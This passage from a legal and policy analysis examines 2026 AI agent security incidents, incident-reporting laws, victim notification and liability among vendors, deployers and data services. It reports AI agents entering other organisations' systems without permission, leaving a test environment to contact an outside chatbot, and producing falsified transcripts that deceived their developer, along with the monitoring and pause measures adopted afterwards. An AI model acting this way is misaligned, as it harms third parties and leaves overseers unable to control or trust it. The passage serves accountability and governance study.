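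Californian law offers little more. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) assesses the incident under SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, all of which define a critical safety incident the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to mass death or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only outside an evaluation designed to provoke this behaviour, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

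Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach met all of these conditions. In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The falsified transcripts that METR later described strengthen the case that they had, but a developer would still have to decide that the risk of catastrophe had increased. That is a difficult judgement to make before sending a report meant to help others assess the risk.

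The other cases lead to similar results.

| Case | AI Act, Article 55 | GDPR and NIS2 | SB 53 | Clear duty on the agent's operator to tell the injured party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Probably applied, because a released model took part | Duties for Hugging Face | Doubtful | None |
| German wiki | Doubtful without clear harm, though OpenAI filed a report | Little to report unless personal data was affected | Doubtful | None |
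| Medicare portal | Depends on the model and the harm | Generally not for an Australian agency | Doubtful without injury | None |
| Tests of other developers' models | Depends on the model and the harm | Possible duties for the companies entered | Doubtful without injury | None |
| UK institute's runs | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | None |

The rules are no better for an ordinary commercial agent. If the hiring agent entered restricted files in December 2026, Article 55 would concern the provider of its underlying model, and that provider might never learn of the incident. The vendor and the employer would not yet have the high-risk duties. The background-check service would have duties under the GDPR, but it might have to discover the intrusion itself.

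### What has changed since July

OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this is OpenAI's estimate of its own system, made after it knew what to look for.

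California's complaint against OpenAI, as IBTimes UK describes it, alleges a later incident in which an agent left its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If that is right, OpenAI's detection had improved more than its ability to stop an agent.

OpenAI is also writing rules on who decides whether to pause a system and how to coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate". This wording lets OpenAI choose when to tell a victim. After the wiki incident, the company called for industry standards on reporting and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. A useful framework would state when a system's owner must be notified, even if nobody can yet show damage.

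California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena around the start of October, as Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of those incidents. Not all of the 80-plus incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. OpenAI says it has cooperated and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

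The dispute also shows how much regulators depend on what a developer chooses to tell them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information". The lawsuit seeks an injunction and civil penalties. Liability law determines whether an injured organisation can recover its own losses.

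The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and other developers, and members of a Senate subcommittee have written to OpenAI's chief executive asking for answers, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Leading AI companies have signed a non-binding White House agreement to develop AI responsibly. New York's reporting law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, would leave much the same gap as SB 53 because it uses the same definition of an incident.

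The European Commission gained powers to enforce Article 55 on 2 August, about three weeks after the breach. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). These powers should make it riskier for a provider to file late or incomplete reports, but they do not change who receives them.

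### What a duty to tell the victim could look like

Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover unreleased models and to require reports before serious harm occurs. A developer could first send a short notice, then a fuller account after containing the problem. Arnold and Llerena would also let authorities share information with vulnerable companies. This would be an improvement, but a warning sent through an authority takes longer than a direct one, and the authority may not know which companies to contact.

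METR has proposed independent investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the access investigators would need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models themselves. METR also suggests that narrower early investigations could establish basic facts sooner. These investigations could help an affected organisation understand an incident months later, but the organisation needs to know about the intrusion within hours so it can change its credentials and check its data.

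A simple, direct duty could require a company that has good reason to believe its agent entered another organisation's account or system without permission to tell that organisation promptly, without waiting to prove damage. The company would say when the access happened, what the agent appears to have reached and whether it has stopped, and name someone with the power to stop it. Further details could follow, as the GDPR already allows for reports to authorities.

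The main objection is volume. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents across several developers. If companies reported every odd web request, recipients would soon stop reading the notices. OpenAI's July update suggests a workable threshold by distinguishing access to a whole platform, access to a single account, and use of services open to everyone. The first two could trigger an individual notice. A regular summary to an authority would usually be enough for the third, unless the agent disrupted the service or put pressure on a person.

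A company may be unable to identify every victim, or police may ask it to delay telling them. It could then inform the platform or an authority and record why it did not notify the victims directly. These exceptions should be narrow, because the company has an interest in keeping an embarrassing incident quiet.

Even without a new law, the hiring vendor and the background-check service could agree in their contract to warn each other within 24 hours of any unauthorised access by an agent, and to provide a contact who can stop it. The owner of a dormant wiki or a volunteer who maintains open-source software has no such contract, and would have to rely on the operator to warn them voluntarily.

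## Who is liable when several parties contributed to the harm?

A timely warning can limit the harm an agent does, but someone still has to pay for the harm that remains. In the hiring example, the background-check service supplied someone else's record, the vendor's agent acted on it, and the employer let the rejection go out without reading it. In the EU, the candidate's best claim is probably against the employer under the GDPR, and it can cover her whole loss even though the other two companies contributed. The EU's new product liability rules expressly cover AI but are unlikely to help her, because they do not compensate people who have lost only money or an opportunity.

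### Many hands, and the person nearest the mistake

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is morally responsible for it. He did not think the answer was to blame only the person at the top, or everyone collectively. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software and added three more obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability for them.

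Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh updated the argument in 2023 for algorithmic supply chains, in which several companies' services together produce one result. Each company can see only a few steps along the chain, a limit the researchers call the "accountability horizon". The employer knows the vendor and perhaps the background-check service, but probably not the company that sold records to that service.

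Sometimes no company's product is faulty by itself. In *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren cites an experiment in which two AI models together wrote vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when each worked alone. The experiment concerned deliberate misuse, so the person who combined the models would be an obvious person to blame. There might be no such person if two companies' agents met by chance and caused harm together.

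Blame often falls on whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A human operator who had little control over the technology takes the blame and so protects it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver. Fink calls an overseer who absorbs responsibility in this way a "liability sponge". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) also warns against putting people into delegation chains merely to absorb liability.

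If a recruiter approves a false match, the candidate would normally sue the employer, because employers are usually liable for their employees' mistakes at work. The recruiter is easy to blame, but is more likely to face discipline or dismissal than a lawsuit. The employer may then have to pay for a fault in software that it could not inspect.

### Product liability for software and connected services

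The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products even if they were not careless. The consolidated text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2024), defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Software now counts as a product. The recitals in *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2024) add that this includes software supplied over the internet, and that the provider of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

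| Party in the hiring example | Could it be liable under the Directive? |
|---|---|
| Vendor | Yes, as the agent's manufacturer |
| Model provider | Yes, if its model is a defective component that made the agent defective |
| Background-check service | Possibly, as the provider of a "related service" |
| Employer | Only if it built the agent, put its own name on it or substantially modified it |
| Importer or authorised representative | Yes, if the manufacturer is outside the EU |

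The background-check service is the difficult case. The Directive does not treat information as a product, so a false record is not a defective product. But a digital service counts as a component if the product needs it to perform a function and the manufacturer integrated it or consented to its integration. One example in the recitals is the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A service that supplies criminal records to a hiring agent looks similar, so it could be a defective component.

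Under the recitals, a manufacturer does not consent to a component merely by making a technical connection possible, recommending a brand or failing to prohibit the component. The vendor could use this rule in its defence if the employer connected its own background-check service. The defence seems weaker if the vendor designed the agent to find tools by itself, because the agent then made the connection as the vendor intended. Courts must also consider how other connected products will foreseeably affect the agent. A manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

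Several rules help an injured person who faces a chain of companies:

- If several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim the full amount from any of them.
- A manufacturer cannot reduce its liability to her because an outsider, such as a hacker, also contributed.
- No contract between the companies can limit what they owe her.
- If she presents a plausible claim, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not, the court presumes that the product was defective.

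A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. In a claim about an AI system, the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. A court can also presume a defect if legally required logging is missing. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

The Directive's rule on evidence applies only to defendants and leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the candidate sued only the vendor, she could not use the Directive to get the service's log. She would therefore have a reason to sue every company that might hold evidence, including some that did nothing wrong.

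### Which losses the Directive covers

Under the Directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data, and for the financial consequences of that damage. The recitals exclude purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination if there is no other damage.

| Harm from a defective agent | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An agent that controls the heating lets the pipes burst in someone's home | Yes |
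| A personal assistant deletes family photographs that have no backup | Yes |
| A rejection causes a medically recognised psychological illness, and the person loses income because of it | Yes, in principle |
| A rejection costs someone an interview or a salary | No |
| An agent's advice causes an investor to lose money | No |
| An agent corrupts a company's database | No, because companies cannot claim and professional data do not count |

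The fifth row conflicts with an example that Nannini and colleagues use to illustrate the Directive. In it, an advisory agent recommends a sale based on out-of-date data and costs a client a significant sum. They may be right that the agent was unsafe to use, but the Directive also requires a type of loss that it covers. The client would need to rely on contract law, financial regulation or national liability law instead. The organisations whose systems AI agents entered in 2026 could not use the Directive either.

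### National laws and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

EU countries have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, only Hungary had done so by June, while ten other countries had published drafts. The drafts already differ in some respects, although countries may make their rules stricter or weaker than the Directive only where it allows them to. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, although the responsible department said it would meet the deadline. Until a country has made an EU directive national law, people generally cannot enforce it against a private company there.

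The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. If the vendor released its agent earlier, the 1985 rules apply, and it is doubtful that they cover software. A later update can bring the agent under the new rules if it is a substantial modification.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who claim under national fault-based rules. For example, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in some cases. It could therefore have helped with losses that product liability doesn't cover. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) dates the formal withdrawal to 6 October 2025 and gives the reason as "no foreseeable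 agreement" between the Parliament and the Council. AI liability therefore remains mainly a matter for national law (Micallef Grimaud, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, 2026).

Italy has introduced similar tools on its own. Since 30 September 2026, anyone harmed by an AI system there can rely on special rules on disclosure of evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, and can claim directly against the liable company's insurer, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. A candidate in Italy may therefore find it easier to prove her case than one in a country with only ordinary rules.

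In the UK, the Law Commission proposed in October 2026 that software and AI should count as products. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and the final report is due late that year. The United States has still not settled whether an agent is a product or a service.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR covers many of the losses that the product rules leave out. A person can claim compensation for financial loss, distress or similar harm if she proves the harm and shows that a company caused it by breaking the GDPR. A controller escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. A processor is liable only if it broke one of the GDPR's duties for processors or acted outside the controller's lawful instructions.

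If several companies took part in the same processing and are responsible for the damage, each is liable for all of it. The company that pays can then recover the others' shares. It is less clear whether the service's search and the employer's rejection are "the same processing" when each company is a separate controller. The candidate may not need to settle that point. If the employer rejected her by automated means without a legal ground, it committed its own breach of the GDPR, which may have caused her entire loss.

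The Court of Justice held in May 2023 that a GDPR breach entitles people to compensation only if it harmed them, but that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. That case concerned the Austrian postal service's records of people's likely political views. In the *juris* case in April 2024, the court held that a controller cannot escape liability simply by blaming someone who works under its authority. The employer therefore could not escape liability under the GDPR simply by blaming its recruiter.

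The hiring example resembles *Quirin Privatbank*, decided in September 2025, in which a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew him. The Court accepted that feelings such as fear or annoyance can count as damage if the person proves them and shows that the breach caused them. The man who shares the candidate's name might have a similar claim, because the employer received his criminal record without a good reason, but he would first have to learn that this had happened.

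### Negligence, contracts and agency law

A company that Article 82 does not cover may still be liable under national negligence law. The candidate would typically have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss the law recognises. Countries differ on which losses they recognise. German negligence law mainly protects interests such as health and property and generally does not compensate purely financial loss, while French law has no such general limit. The AI Act gives her no right to compensation, but a company's breach of it might help her prove a claim under national law.

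Contracts determine who bears the loss in the end. The vendor's terms may limit its liability to a year's fees, or the service may promise to reimburse the employer for claims about false records. These terms do not bind the candidate, who never agreed to them. The supplier agreements that the AI Act will require for high-risk systems could include such promises, but the Act does not specify who should pay.

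Agency law determines when one person's acts bind another. If a human agent is careless or disloyal, the principal can sue the agent. Software has no money and cannot be a defendant, so the principal has to sue a company behind it. For the same reason, courts tend to treat software as an instrument of the person or company that uses it. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view when it called Perplexity's shopping assistant a tool.

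The best-known case on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, but another page on the airline's website contradicted this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned one company's statements on its own website, so it doesn't show how to divide responsibility among several companies.

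California has put part of this reasoning into law. Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. The vendor in the hiring example therefore could not blame its agent, but it could blame the service or the employer.

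A company can also be another company's agent in the legal sense. In July 2024, a federal court in California allowed a rejected job applicant's discrimination claims against Workday, which supplies hiring software, to proceed in *Mobley v. Workday*. The applicant argued that employers had delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday. The ruling was preliminary and did not find Workday liable, but it shows that an applicant may be able to sue a software supplier even if the employer made the final choice to use the software.

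### The hiring example with three different mistakes

The table shows how the claims differ depending on which one of the three companies made the main mistake. It assumes that the employer is in the EU, the vendor hosts the agent as the employer's processor, and the background-check service is a separate controller.

| Main mistake | Whom the candidate can sue | What she must prove | Who holds the key evidence |
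|---|---|---|---|
| The service wrongly reports that the date of birth matches | The service, and probably the employer | The record is not hers, the company broke the GDPR, and the breach caused her damage | The service and its data supplier |
| The service reports a match on name only, but the vendor's agent treats it as confirmed | The employer under the GDPR; the vendor mainly under national law | The same against the employer; usually a lack of reasonable care by the vendor | The vendor |
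| The vendor's agent holds doubtful rejections for review, but the employer switches this off | The employer | Software alone made the decision without a legal ground, and this caused her damage | The employer, and the vendor if it keeps the settings history |

If the service reported a false match, it probably breached its duty to keep personal data accurate. It may also have needed specific legal permission to handle criminal records. The employer could argue that it had no reason to doubt the match, which would be a good defence to a negligence claim. That defence is weaker against a GDPR claim, because the employer still has to justify sending a rejection that nobody had read. She can ask the service for a copy of her data, but she may need a court order to find out how it made the match.

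American law deals more directly with this mistake. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a reporting agency to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals because it compared only first and last names. The Supreme Court let 1,853 of the 8,185 people in the case claim damages over the false matches, because the agency had sent their reports to other companies. The candidate would be in the same position as those 1,853 people, since the service sent its report to the employer.

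If the vendor's agent ignored a clear warning that only the name matched, the vendor made the mistake but may be the hardest party to sue. The duty to keep data accurate falls mainly on the controller, so the vendor could argue that it broke no duty as a processor. The candidate could reply that the employer never instructed the vendor to attach a stranger's record to her application. That argument is plausible but uncertain, and the new product rules don't cover her lost pay. She would do better to sue the employer, which could then try to recover the money under its contract with the vendor.

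If the employer switched off review, it is the main defendant. It might argue that the vendor should not have offered that option, but that is a dispute between the two companies. The settings history would show who changed the setting and when. The vendor might share the blame if it presented review as optional and did not warn about false matches.

The amount at stake may be small in all three versions because the candidate lost only a chance of a job. Suppose five people were due to be interviewed for a job that would have paid her €10,000 more over the period a court considers. If her chance was one in five, a court that compensates lost chances might award €2,000. A court that requires her to show she would probably have got the job might award nothing for lost pay, leaving only her claim for distress. Either way, a lawsuit could easily cost more than she would win, so rules that make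 claims cheaper may matter as much as rules on who is liable.

### Competing ways to allocate responsibility

The simplest proposal is to make the deployer pay first. The deployer chose the agent, benefits from it and is usually the only company the affected person knows. In 2020 the European Parliament recommended that operators of high-risk AI be liable even when they are not at fault. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for people who build agents, tells them to assume that liability falls on the deployer unless a contract assigns it elsewhere. But a small employer cannot inspect the vendor's software or negotiate its terms, and if the employer pays for every fault, the vendor has less reason to fix the software.

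Others would make the provider pay first. Shapira and colleagues summarise legal scholarship that would hold developers liable for defective designs, or make them give up profits earned unjustly at others' expense. The scholars argue that developers will design safer products if unsafe ones cost them money. A single fix by the vendor also protects applicants to every employer that uses its agent. Provider liability works badly when the harm comes from how a customer uses the product, for example if an employer disables a safeguard. The vendor might then remove useful settings or charge careful employers for the mistakes of careless ones.

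When an agent uses a customer's account on another company's platform, *Delegation Rights* (2026) assigns responsibility for each risk to the party best able to prevent or control it. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's permissions and for missing logs, the platform for weak basic security, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding required warnings. This seems a fair way to divide a loss once the facts are known, but a rejected candidate would have to find out what went wrong before she knew whom to sue.

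Joint liability spares her that investigation, because she can recover everything from one company and leave the companies to divide the loss. Suppose her loss is €8,000, and a court finds the service 50% responsible, the vendor 30% and the employer 20%. The employer pays her €8,000 and recovers €4,000 from the service and €2,400 from the vendor, so it bears €1,600. If the service is insolvent, the employer bears €5,600, which is 70% of the loss, although it was only 20% responsible. This is hard on the employer, but without joint liability the candidate would lose the €4,000, and she had no part in choosing the service.

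Compulsory insurance would help compensate people when the liable company is insolvent. EU countries already require it for cars, and the Parliament's 2020 proposal would have required it for operators of high-risk AI. Insurers could also demand logs and tests before covering an agent. However, they need data on past losses to set a price, and little exists for agents. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis which found that traditional insurers are adding broad AI exclusions, while specialist insurers cover only narrow risks. If governments made insurance compulsory too early, careful companies might be unable to buy it, or might pay the same high price as careless ones. Italy's direct claim against insurers avoids this problem, but it helps the affected person only if the company has suitable insurance.

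The last proposal is to settle responsibility each time one agent delegates to another. Jenkins and colleagues call for research into when duties to monitor, step in and compensate should pass to the next party. Tomašev and colleagues offer a more specific design in which liability follows the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B is responsible to A for C's failure and cannot avoid this by blaming C, though B can then claim against C. B must also check C's work and pass on signed proof of the check.

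Tomašev and colleagues propose adding "liability firebreaks" to long chains. At these points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for new authority. In practice, a company would have to accept the liability on the agent's behalf. Before the hiring agent passed a search to an unfamiliar sub-agent, for example, the vendor would have to guarantee the result or the agent would have to ask the employer. This would make the vendor consider the cost of a mistake before it happened, and it would identify a responsible company even if nobody could trace the fault.

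Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it. Frequent stops could lead to the approval fatigue that makes human review unreliable, and a small vendor might promise to cover losses it could not pay. The framework also assumes that the person harmed is a party to the chain of contracts. The candidate is not, so even a perfectly documented transfer of liability from the employer to the vendor would give her nothing by itself. The framework could work alongside joint liability. Each hand-over would then determine how the companies share the loss among themselves, and the candidate would keep her claim against every company responsible for it.
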